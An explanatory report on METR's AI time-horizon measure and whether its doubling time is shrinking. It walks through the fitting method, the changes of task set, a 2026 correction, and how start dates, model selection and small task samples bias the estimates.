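# Is the doubling time of frontier AI capability shrinking? The evidence and the difficulty of estimating it

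## What is a doubling time of AI capability, and what would it mean for it to shrink?

A doubling time is how long an exponentially growing quantity takes to double, so a shorter doubling time means faster growth. Money that earns 7% a year doubles in about ten years. Since March 2025, researchers have applied the idea to AI progress by tracking the length of task that the best AI systems can complete, where length means the time a skilled person needs for the task. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure and found a doubling time of about seven months. Later estimates are as low as about three months. Over two years, task length would grow about 11-fold with a seven-month doubling time and 256-fold with a three-month one. Researchers disagree about whether progress sped up once, is still speeding up, or only looks faster because of how they measure it.

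AI developers track progress with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, note that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, meaning that the best systems score close to the maximum. A harder benchmark then replaces the old one, but their scores are not directly comparable. Measuring tasks by how long they take a person avoids this problem. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains for lay readers, any task, trivial or hard, takes a person some amount of time, so very different tests fit on one scale.

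### From test results to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take people seconds. A mid-length task, writing a program to convert data between two formats by inferring the rules from examples, takes 56 minutes. The longest takes 30 hours. The researchers timed skilled people on most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful attempts as each task's human time. The geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n completion times, gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. They had to estimate the human time for 21 tasks. METR calls this suite TH1. Its January 2026 successor, TH1.1, has 228 tasks.

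Each AI model then attempts each task several times (about eight in the original paper), and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. The next step fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that statisticians use for probabilities, to one model's results:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the task's human time. The fitting procedure finds the values of h and β that make the curve best match the model's successes and failures, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon, the human time at which the model succeeds half the time. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) define the horizon without assuming a particular curve,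 as the human time at which a model's success rate crosses the chosen percentage. They also doubt the logistic version's assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time.

The same curve yields the 80% time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues found to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If it is five times shorter, a model with a 50% horizon of one hour would succeed at about 80% of twelve-minute tasks and, because the curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, about 20% of five-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is not really a separate measurement, though, because the fit adjusts only h and β. Better results on very long tasks can therefore lower a model's 80% horizon, according to a later METR note by one of the paper's main authors.

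### What a time horizon is not

In a two-hour time horizon, the two hours refer to how long a task takes a human, not how long an AI system can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new measurements, describes the horizon as a measure of task difficulty. AI agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, largely because they take fewer steps. An agent could also run for days on a problem it will never solve, and this would not lengthen its horizon.

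METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. It uses "long task" to mean work that nobody could trivially split into independent parts, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes the next fault.

A model that succeeds "half the time" on tasks of a given length could solve each task in half its attempts, or it could always solve half of the tasks and never the rest. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, fell in between. METR put its horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

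Task lengths are based on how long the work takes a capable person who is new to the project, closer to a new hire than to an experienced colleague. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors a handful of real issues from one of METR's code repositories. The contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code, and the AI models' success rates fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. Horizons also vary with the kind of work. METR has found them 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. An eight-hour horizon on software tasks therefore represents less than a day of an experienced employee's work, and falls even further short of a whole job.

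### From time horizons to a doubling time

One horizon says nothing about speed. For that, researchers plot the horizons of many models against their release dates, usually keeping only frontier models, the most capable ones at a given date. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) uses a strict rule for this: a model counts only if its horizon exceeds every earlier one. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so that equal distances stand for equal multiplications, and the step from one minute to two is as tall as the step from one hour to two. Exponential growth appears on such a chart as a straight line. The researchers fit that line by ordinary regression:

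ln h = a + b × (release date)

The horizon doubles each time ln h rises by ln 2 (about 0.693), so the doubling time is ln 2 / b, in days if b is the slope per day. Nguyen and Fithian stress that the horizons are calculated without using release dates, so the straight line is a finding rather than a product of the method.

For example, METR (2026) puts the time horizon of GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023, at 3.5 minutes on the TH1.1 tasks, and that of GPT-5 at 214 minutes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, dates GPT-5 to 7 August 2025, 877 days later. The horizon grew by a factor of 214 / 3.5, or about 61, which is about 5.9 doublings (2^5.9 ≈ 61). Dividing 877 days by 5.9 gives a doubling time of about 148 days. The slope gives the same result. The natural log of the horizon rose by ln 61, or about 4.11, over the 877 days, which is 0.00469 per day, and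 ln 2 (0.693) divided by 0.00469 is about 148.

A doubling time estimated from only two models is unreliable, because anything unusual about either one directly affects the result. METR fits a trend to all its frontier models together, and for those since 2023 this gives a doubling time of 131 days on the same tasks.

An error that scales every human time by the same factor doesn't change the estimated doubling time. If every human time were twice too long, the true horizons would be 1.75 and 107 minutes, which are still 5.9 doublings apart. An error that grows or shrinks with task length does change the estimate, because it changes the slope of the trend line. Forecasts can also be more sensitive to errors in the doubling time than to errors in the starting horizon. Kwa and colleagues start from o1, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 39 minutes, and assume a doubling time of 218 days. A horizon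 of one working month, 167 hours, is then about eight doublings or 4.8 years away. Halving the starting horizon delays that point by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time delays it by another 4.8 years.

### How uncertain the numbers are

METR estimates a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.9) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (117 to 480). The intervals come from the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. Kwa and colleagues randomly draw task families, then tasks within those families, then runs of each task. They draw with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. They do this 10,000 times, recomputing the estimates each time, and the middle 95% of the results forms the interval.

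If GPT-4's horizon were at the bottom of its interval and GPT-5's at the top, the same 877 days would contain 8.2 doublings of 107 days each. The opposite case gives 4.1 doublings of 215 days each. That range is too wide because the errors tend to be correlated, since a sample with many easy tasks raises every model's estimated horizon. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope than in any single horizon.

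According to METR, the bootstrap intervals describe how much the estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks. They don't account for the choice of models, the start date or any systematic error in the human times. So two analysts who start from different years could publish doubling times whose intervals do not overlap, even if neither made a mistake in the calculation.

### Capability in points: item response theory and the ECI

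METR's curve adapts item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of tasks and the ability of test-takers together, on one scale. Its usual formula is:

P(correct) = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

Kwa and colleagues measure a task's difficulty by the logarithm of the time it takes humans. A model's ability is then also the logarithm of a time, and they can calculate each model's horizon separately. Ordinary item response theory has no independent measure of difficulty, so it has to infer which tasks are hard from who fails them, and its ability scores have no units.

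The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) works in a similar way and takes in far more tests, 41 benchmarks on Epoch AI's own description. The method comes from Ho and colleagues, who fitted the formula

score = σ(α × (C − D))

to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. C is a model's capability, D a benchmark's difficulty, and α the steepness with which scores on that benchmark rise. No model has to sit every test. Overlaps link the benchmarks, much as common opponents let one rank two chess players who have never met. Strictly speaking this is a cousin of item response theory, since it uses average scores on whole benchmarks and not the answers to single questions. One awkward result is that splitting a benchmark in two would roughly double its weight.

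The ECI's scale is arbitrary, because adding the same number to every C and D leaves the fit exactly as good. Epoch AI fixes the scale by assigning scores to two models. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capability, gives these scores as 130 points for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. Scores of 30 and 50 would have worked equally well, so a rise from 75 to 150 points would not mean that anything had doubled. The ECI therefore has no doubling time of its own, and its pace is measured in points per year. Epoch AI itself calls an ECI value, taken alone, an abstract number.

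It can borrow a doubling time from METR, however. Ho and colleagues compared models that appear in both data sets and found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises more or less in a straight line with capability:

h (in minutes) = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The fit is good, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect. On the paper's own scale, which differs from the public points, the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year. By this conversion, the horizon grows 7.6-fold a year and doubles about every four months. The paper's main text gives around five months, but the calculation in its footnote comes to four. If the conversion holds, a steady rise in points means a constant doubling time, and a faster rise means a shorter one.

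### Three things that "acceleration" can mean

Sometimes the word refers to a one-off jump in level. The horizon rises suddenly and then grows with the same doubling time as before, so a logarithmic chart shows two parallel lines with a step between them. Kwa and colleagues consider this possibility for 2024 and early 2025, when developers had begun training models to carry out long sequences of actions. That training may have given a one-time boost by capturing the easiest gains, although they thought a lasting increase in the growth rate more likely. A jump is easy to mistake for faster growth because a single line fitted across the step comes out too steep.

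A lasting change of pace looks like a kink, where a straight line turns steeper at some date and then continues straight. Ho and colleagues use this definition when they search for acceleration. They fit two joined straight segments, estimate from the data where they join, and divide the later slope by the earlier one. On a chart of log horizons, a ratio of two would mean that the doubling time had halved once and then stayed constant.

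The doubling time may also keep shrinking, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. This is superexponential growth, which curves upward throughout on a logarithmic chart. Suppose the first doubling takes 200 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so they take 200, 180, 162 days and so on. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 2,000 days. Kwa and colleagues argue that an AI's time horizon at a given success rate would in fact be infinite if the AI could do every task that human experts can do at that rate. If anyone builds such a system, the trend must bend upward at some point before then, but the argument doesn't show when.

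Strictly speaking, the doubling time is shrinking only in this last case. After a kink, it is shorter than before but constant. The invented cases below all start from a doubling time of 200 days.

| Case | Shape on a logarithmic chart | Doublings by day 500 | By day 1,000 | By day 1,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No acceleration | Straight line | 2.5 | 5 | 9 |
| Fourfold jump at the start, then the old pace | Step, then a parallel line | 4.5 | 7 | 11 |
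| Doubling time drops to 100 days and stays there | Kink, then a steeper straight line | 5 | 10 | 18 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Upward curve | 2.7 | 6.6 | 21.9 |

By day 500, the upward curve is only 0.2 doublings ahead of the curve with no acceleration. Its horizon is about 17% longer, while METR's error bars have historically been a factor of about two in each direction. The jump and the kink are also hard to tell apart at that stage, at 4.5 and 5 doublings. By day 1,800, the upward curve has overtaken all the others, and it reaches infinity 200 days later.

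## How have METR's own estimates changed?

Between March 2025 and January 2026, METR published doubling times for the 50% time horizon ranging from 89 to 212 days. Most of that spread comes from differences in the period each figure covers. A change of tasks and the arrival of new models each explain part of the rest.

### The first estimate, March 2025

Kwa and colleagues took their 170 tasks from three sets. HCAST, a collection of software tasks, supplied 97 that take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven problems in machine-learning research engineering, each rated at eight hours. The researchers wrote the other 66 themselves. This set, called SWAA, consists of single steps of software work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds. Without these short tasks, the series could hardly have started before 2023. GPT-2, for example, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a time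 horizon of two seconds.

The human timings came from more than 800 attempts by skilled people, totaling 2,529 hours of work. On HCAST and RE-Bench, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, and METR left out the failures when it calculated how long each task takes. Leaving them out probably affects the horizons more than the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The post did not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the longest tasks look too short and growth look slower than it was.

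The first version of the paper put the doubling time at 212 days (about seven months, or 3.3-fold growth a year), with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days, for models released from 2019 to early 2025. The 80% time horizon grew at almost the same pace. Two of the early data points are approximations, because OpenAI no longer offered the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The researchers tested the closest models still available and plotted them at the originals' release dates.

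Kwa and colleagues also thought the trend might have sped up in 2024. In the first version of their paper, a fit to 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 104 days. A later revision, which adds OpenAI's o3, gives 143 days for the 2024 models and 207 days (166 to 240) for the whole series. In the revision, o3 lies well above the long-run trend line, and a gap this large would be rare if the old trend still held (p = 0.006).

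In both versions, the researchers put little confidence in the shorter trend because it was based on so few models from 2024 and 2025, six in the first version and seven in the revision. With so few points, a change in one or two horizons can change the slope substantially, as the shift from 104 to 143 days suggests. Dropping the SWAA tasks and starting in 2023 gave a weaker hint of acceleration, with a growth rate about 20% faster than the rate since 2019.

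During the rest of 2025, METR kept the task set and added models, from o3 in April to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in December. The full-period doubling time fell from 212 to 196 days. A trend line that starts in 2019 responds slowly to a few new points at its end, so the recent doubling time could have fallen much more. In January 2026, one of the paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), estimated that time horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since publication. A seven-month doubling time would have produced 2.4-fold growth over that period. Sixfold growth corresponds to a doubling time of about three and a half months.

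### A larger task set, January 2026

TH1.1 replaced the original task set, which all of these figures are based on. METR added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 tasks and changed 53 others, which brought the total from 170 to 228 and left only 102 of the original tasks unchanged. Some of the old tasks had confusing descriptions or faulty scoring, or let a model pass without doing the intended work. Of the 53 changed tasks, 26 received a new human completion time.

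METR changed its tasks mainly to measure stronger models. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the error bars at the top of the range. The upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's confidence interval fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times. But METR had human timings for only five of the 31 long tasks, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

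METR then recalculated the doubling time for three periods, without adding any newer models. Over the full series, it was 196.5 days, compared with 195.8 on the old tasks. For models since 2023, it fell from 165 days to 131, and for models since 2024, from 109 to 89. METR described progress since 2023 as 20% more rapid, which is slightly imprecise, because a 21% shorter doubling time means 26% more doublings per year.

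### Why the line became steeper

The new tasks shortened the estimated doubling time because they lowered the horizons of early models and raised those of later ones. If they had scaled every horizon by the same factor, the doubling time would not have changed.

| Model | Horizon on TH1 (minutes) | Horizon on TH1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
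| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

On the new tasks, GPT-5's time horizon is 5.9 doublings longer than the first GPT-4's, or one doubling every 148 days. On the old tasks, it is 25.6 times as long, which is 4.7 doublings, or one every 187 days. The new estimates add about 1.25 doublings over the same period, roughly half because GPT-4's estimated horizon is shorter and half because GPT-5's is longer.

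On TH1, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon more than 50% longer than the March version's, so the old data showed clear progress during 2023. On TH1.1, the two horizons are nearly equal. The new chart is therefore flat through 2023 and has to rise faster afterwards to reach the 2025 models.

The doubling time since 2024 also fell, but neither version of GPT-4 can explain that, because both date from 2023 and are excluded from that fit. A likelier cause is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, near the start of the shorter period. In METR's side-by-side tests, its horizon fell from 9.2 minutes in the old set-up to 5 minutes in the new one. The horizons of all five 2025 models in the table rose, so the line for the shorter period also became steeper.

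When METR changed its tasks, it also switched its evaluation software from Vivaria, which it had developed itself, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. On the original tasks, the switch alone lowered the estimate for GPT-4o from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and for o3 from 94 to 78, but raised the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 122 to 164. METR attributes a relatively small share of the overall change to the software, and on the new tasks three models scored nearly the same on both systems. METR ran the March 2023 GPT-4 on the new tasks with the old software, so the switch cannot have caused the 35% fall in that model's estimate.

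METR also re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer available. Of those 14, 11 count as frontier models, compared with 17 in the old series. The drop in the estimated doubling time from 165 to 131 days is therefore mostly due to the change in tasks, with some contribution from software, the choice of models and chance.

Changing the tasks can push the horizons of weak and strong models in opposite directions, because tasks that take people a few minutes largely determine the horizon of a model like GPT-4, while tasks that take hours determine GPT-5's. GPT-4's horizon falls if the new short tasks are harder for AI than old ones of the same human length, and GPT-5's rises if the new long tasks are easier for AI than their human times suggest. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because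 it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It considers the new set better overall, but accepts that TH1.1 measures a slightly different quantity.

The full-period figure barely changed, for two reasons. METR did not test GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so it kept their old horizons and joined them to the new ones. The two GPT-4 versions also sit near the middle of the longer series, where lowering a point worsens the line's fit but barely changes its slope. METR found that the joined series follows a straight line slightly less closely than the old one.

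### The correction of March 2026

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected an error in the curve that turns a model's successes and failures into a time horizon. The horizon h and the steepness β should simply take the values that fit the results best. As METR (2026) explained in a note later that month, the program had instead been maximising

C × (fit to the data) − β², with C = 10

The second term penalizes steep curves. Statisticians often use such penalties, called regularization, to stop a model from fitting noise. Here the penalty amounted to assuming that success falls gently as tasks get longer, even where the data showed a sharper drop, so it made every success curve a little too shallow. METR considers pulling the steepness towards zero poorly motivated.

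A shallower curve lengthens the estimated time horizon of a strong model and shortens that of a weak one, because the success rate changes more slowly with task length. Suppose that a strong model succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks. Its curve falls to 50% at four hours with β = 1, but at about 5.7 hours with β = 0.8. Now suppose that a weak model succeeds at only 20% of one-hour tasks. Its success rate reaches 50% on 15-minute tasks with β = 1, but only on tasks of about 11 minutes with β = 0.8.

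So by making the success curves too shallow, the penalty tended to raise the 50% horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones, with little effect in between. Since the strong models are also the recent ones, this made the trend line too steep. Effectively removing the penalty, by setting C to 100,000, cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. The 80% horizons had generally been too low, and the correction changed those of earlier models more.

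The correction had only a modest effect on the doubling time. Cutting a model's horizon by 20% removes about a third of a doubling. TH1.1 puts 6.5 doublings between the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, so taking a third of a doubling off the later model would lengthen the average doubling time between them by about 5%. Any rise in GPT-4's horizon estimate would lengthen it slightly more. By this rough estimate, the correction cannot explain the gap between a doubling time of seven months and one of three.

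The same setting had hardly affected the trend a year earlier, when Kwa and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty for the original paper. By 2026 the best models were close to the upper end of the task set, which left few tasks to determine the long-task end of their curves. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a corrected horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, and no task in the set is longer than 30 hours. Estimates in that range depend more on assumptions about the shape of the curve, so METR marks anything above 16 hours as unreliable. It added this warning in May, along with Claude Mythos Preview.

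The curves can still be flattened without any penalty, because models occasionally fail tasks that take a person a few seconds or minutes, and these failures make the whole fitted curve shallower. When METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as if the model had passed every task under 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the assumed results were better. Most of the other reasonable choices METR tried also lowered the latest models' horizons, though generally not beyond the existing confidence intervals. If those alternatives are closer to the truth, the published trend is still a little too steep for recent models.

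An outside calculation suggests that the trend since 2023 still holds after the correction. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a study of whether AI coding agents might replace purchased software, used METR's public data in October 2026 to calculate a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023, close to METR's January figure of 131. The two figures are not quite comparable, because by October METR had both corrected the old horizons and added models from 2026. The correction lengthens the doubling time, while strong new models can shorten it, so the figures may be close partly because these effects cancelled out.

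### The figures side by side

The table lists METR's doubling times in order of publication. The last column shows the factor by which the horizon would grow in a year at that pace, calculated as 2^(365/d), where d is the doubling time in days. METR computed all of these figures before the March 2026 correction.

| Published in | Models released | Task set | Doubling time (days) | 95% interval (days) | Growth per year |
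|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version of the paper, March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | TH1 | 212 | 171–249 | 3.3× |
| First version of the paper, March 2025 | 2024 only | TH1 | 104 | – | 11× |
| Revised paper | 2019 to April 2025 | TH1 | 207 | 166–240 | 3.4× |
| Revised paper | 2024 only | TH1 | 143 | – | 5.9× |
| TH1.1 release, January 2026 | 2019 to November 2025 | TH1 | 195.8 | 162–223 | 3.6× |
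| TH1.1 release, January 2026 | 2023 to November 2025 | TH1 | 165.3 | 129–211 | 4.6× |
| TH1.1 release, January 2026 | 2024 to November 2025 | TH1 | 108.9 | – | 10× |
| TH1.1 release, January 2026 | 2019 to November 2025 | TH1.1, with TH1 values before 2023 | 196.5 | – | 3.6× |
| TH1.1 release, January 2026 | 2023 to November 2025 | TH1.1 | 130.8 | 107–161 | 6.9× |
| TH1.1 release, January 2026 | 2024 to November 2025 | TH1.1 | 88.6 | – | 17× |

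The paper's headline doubling time in 2025 was 212 days, and METR's lowest estimate in 2026 was 88.6 days. These estimates use different start dates, task sets and models, so the difference between them does not measure a change in the pace of AI. METR published the 88.6-day estimate alongside two others, 196.5 and 130.8 days, based on largely the same horizons. The three estimates cover overlapping periods, and all include the models since 2024.

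The drop in the estimated doubling time from 165 to 131 days, or from 109 to 89, is also not evidence of acceleration, because METR changed how it measures while the calendar period stayed the same. METR points out that 131 days lies within the old interval of 129 to 211 days, though only just. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the interval covers the estimates that an entirely new set of tasks might produce, whereas two thirds of the TH1.1 tasks come from the old set.

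The estimates of 212, 207 and 195.8 days are the easiest to compare because they share a task set and a starting year and differ mainly in the models included. They shorten slightly, but the change is well within the intervals. Comparing different periods on the same tasks is a fairer way to look for a faster recent pace. On TH1, the doubling time falls from 196 to 165 to 109 days as the starting year gets later, a pattern that was present before METR changed any tasks. The contrast is larger on TH1.1, but METR gives no interval for either of the figures since 2024.

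METR published its next revision, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the revision adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. The same article gives the original plot's doubling time as four months, which matches TH1.1's figure for models since 2023, but the original paper's estimate was seven months.

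## How much depends on the start date, the models and the tasks?

Three models from METR's January 2026 table are enough to suggest that AI progress has sped up. GPT-4 (released 14 March 2023) has a 50% time horizon of 3.5 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 February 2025) has one of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025) has one of 320 minutes. The horizon doubled every 174 days on average between the first two models (4.1 doublings in 713 days) and every 113 days between the last two (2.4 doublings in 273 days).

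But the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon runs from 170 to 729 minutes. If its horizon were at the bottom of that interval and nothing else changed, the recent doubling time would be 182 days, slightly longer than before. At the top, it would be 76 days. If the horizon had kept doubling every 174 days after February 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 would have reached 178 minutes, which is also inside the interval. Overestimating this one model's horizon by a factor of 1.8 would be enough to produce the whole speed-up.

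The same error matters much less over a longer period because it is spread over more doublings. GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 are 986 days and 6.5 doublings apart, which gives a doubling time of 151 days. The two ends of the interval give 176 and 128 days.

How much an error matters also depends on which models it affects. An error that affects all models equally only moves the trend line up or down, while one that grows with task length changes its slope. An error that affects only the newest models bends the end of the line, which looks just like a recent acceleration.

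### Why the slope is better known than any single horizon

Moving one model to the edge of its interval while holding the others fixed exaggerates the uncertainty, because the models' errors are correlated. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.7 between the success rates of different models across tasks. Much of this correlation arises because long tasks are hard for every model. After they allowed for task length and each model's ability, the correlation was still 0.38, so models tend to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks.

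With a correlation of 0.38, much of the error does not cancel out. METR's January 2026 note on the limits of the method describes the error bars for comparisons between models as only "a bit smaller". According to the note, the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 could have been 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56-minute horizon on the original tasks to those two values gives doubling times of 143 and 98 days, respectively.

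The overall trend is estimated more precisely than the time horizon of the newest model METR tested. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, about 20% either side of its midpoint, whereas the newest model's horizon is uncertain by a factor of about two.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a LessWrong post, points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously more capable. Requiring that the intervals not overlap is too strict a test, because each interval allows for the possibility that the tasks were easier or harder, which would have moved both models' results in the same direction. But the post is right that the trend is clear over several years and hard to see within a single year.

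Most objections to METR's doubling times concern the start date, the choice of models and errors in the human times, none of which the interval accounts for.

### Where the recent period starts

METR ran into this problem before it published its results. Kwa and colleagues first measured nine models from 2023 and 2024 and found a doubling time of about six months. When they kept only the 2024 models, it fell to about three months. They concluded that no extrapolation from these data would be robust, and wrote the very short SWAA tasks to extend the series back to 2019. The longer series gave them a much better estimate of the long-run slope, but no more information about the recent one.

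The uncertainty of a fitted slope follows a simple formula:

standard error ≈ s / (√n × spread of release dates)

Here s is the typical scatter of the models around the line, n is the number of models, and the spread is the standard deviation of their release dates. Halving the period halves the spread and, if models are released at a steady rate, also halves n. The standard error then grows by a factor of 2 × √2, or about 2.8. METR's January 2026 figures include 11 record-setting models on the new tasks. At least two date from 2023, so the 89-day doubling time since 2024 is based on at most nine models. An acceleration is the difference between two slopes, so the uncertainty in both affects the estimate.

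A small sample alone makes the recent slope noisy, but as likely to be too shallow as too steep. Choosing the start date after looking at the chart, however, can bias the slope. The table below splits the same series at four models and gives the doubling time on each side, calculated from only the first and last horizons on that side.

| Model at the split | Released | Horizon (minutes) | Days per doubling, from GPT-4 to this model | Days per doubling, from this model to Claude Opus 4.5 |
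|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 5 | 828 | 93 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 60 | 174 | 113 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 121 | 149 | 158 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 214 | 148 | 188 |

Splitting the data at GPT-4o makes progress look nine times faster afterwards. Splitting at o3 shows almost no change, and splitting at GPT-5 shows a slowdown. Between GPT-4o and o3 the horizon doubled about every 74 days, and any trend line that starts in early or mid-2024 includes all of that rapid growth. METR's fit since 2024 uses every record-setting model rather than just two, but it also starts near the low point at GPT-4o, and it gives a doubling time of 89 days, close to the 93 days in the table.

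Ordinary significance tests are valid only if the analyst chose the start date in advance. If someone tests 12 independent dates at the usual 5% level, the chance of finding at least one change of slope that isn't real is 46% (1 − 0.95¹²). The actual chance would be lower because neighbouring start dates share most of their data, but trying several dates always biases the result towards finding a change. Kwa and colleagues left a formal test for a change in 2024 to future work. An analyst can avoid most of the problem by choosing a date for a reason independent of the data, such as the release of the first reasoning models in late 2024, though that leaves even fewer models to fit.

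### Which models count

Fitting the trend only to record-setting models favours overestimates, because a model that scores too high by chance is more likely to count as a record. If a developer releases five equally capable models, and each estimate has an independent random error of about 25%, the highest estimate will on average be about a third too high, and the trend line will include it.

METR added more than a dozen models to its chart in 2025, far more than in the early years of the series, so recent records are more likely to be lucky overestimates. That makes the recent slope a little too steep, whereas a constant number of releases per year would raise the whole line without changing its slope. The effect is limited, since overestimating a horizon by a third adds only 0.4 doublings.

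METR's chart also omits some models, and METR warns readers not to treat it as a complete record of the most capable ones. Each evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR prioritizes those that help assess the risks of autonomous AI. As of the page's last update in May 2026, it had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. A gap in the middle of a long series has little effect, but a missing model at the end can make the recent slope too steep if that model would have been below the line, or too shallow if it would have been above.

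Release dates also add noise, because companies choose them for commercial reasons and releases tend to bunch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 came out 51 days apart, and o3 has twice the horizon. Those two releases alone would imply a doubling time of 51 days, but rival companies developed the models, and neither made all that progress in seven weeks. If Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 a month earlier or later, the 113-day doubling time would have been 101 or 125 days. A general change in the delay between training and release would also bias the slope. If companies began to release models sooner after training, horizons would appear to grow faster for a while even if research had not sped up. Kwa and colleagues replaced release dates with estimated training dates and found that their long-run result largely held.

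### A handful of tasks

In 2025 the best models' horizons grew from about one hour to almost five. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 LessWrong post by shash42, points out that only 14 tasks in METR's original set take people between one and four hours. Solving one or two more of them could lengthen a model's horizon considerably.

METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at 59 minutes, even though the model succeeded at roughly 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours. It failed all six tasks in the range from two to four hours, mostly cybersecurity contests, and those failures pulled the fitted curve below its actual success rate on tasks of half an hour to two hours. One speculative explanation in the post is that Anthropic avoided training the model on cybersecurity for safety reasons.

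An underestimate for this model would matter a great deal, because the pace seems to change around its release. METR's interval for its horizon on the new tasks is 32 to 106 minutes. If the true horizon were 90 minutes instead of 60, the doubling time would be 152 days before the model's release and 149 days after, so the apparent acceleration in 2025 would disappear. The long-run slope would hardly change.

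The post also suggests that METR's logistic curve produces the exponential trend almost automatically. The replies largely answer this. A METR employee, speaking personally, replaced the logistic curve with a straight line and still found exponential growth. Another reader estimated each horizon only from tasks of similar length and got wider intervals but a similar trend. The post's author then moved towards the view that the choice of curve doesn't matter for the trend. The choice can still affect the estimate for a single model. One commenter judged by eye from its success rates that Claude Opus 4.5 was one or two months ahead of the trend, whereas its estimated horizon put it four and a half months ahead.

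The commenters also showed how few additional tasks can double the horizon. GPT-5 succeeded at about 70% of the 170 original tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 at about 75%, a difference of eight or nine tasks, while the horizon roughly doubled.

Having few tasks adds noise, and the choice of topics could also bias the result. According to descriptions published by METR's collaborators, most tasks in the middle range involve cybersecurity or machine learning, where developers are already trying to improve their models. The post raises the concern, without accusing anyone of training for METR's chart, that horizons would grow faster on these topics than on software work in general. That would make the slope too steep, and increasingly so if developers have focused more on these topics since 2024. METR accepts part of this concern in its January note. Any task that a program can grade can also be used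 for training, so it is hard to build such tasks without overstating how well models do in real work.

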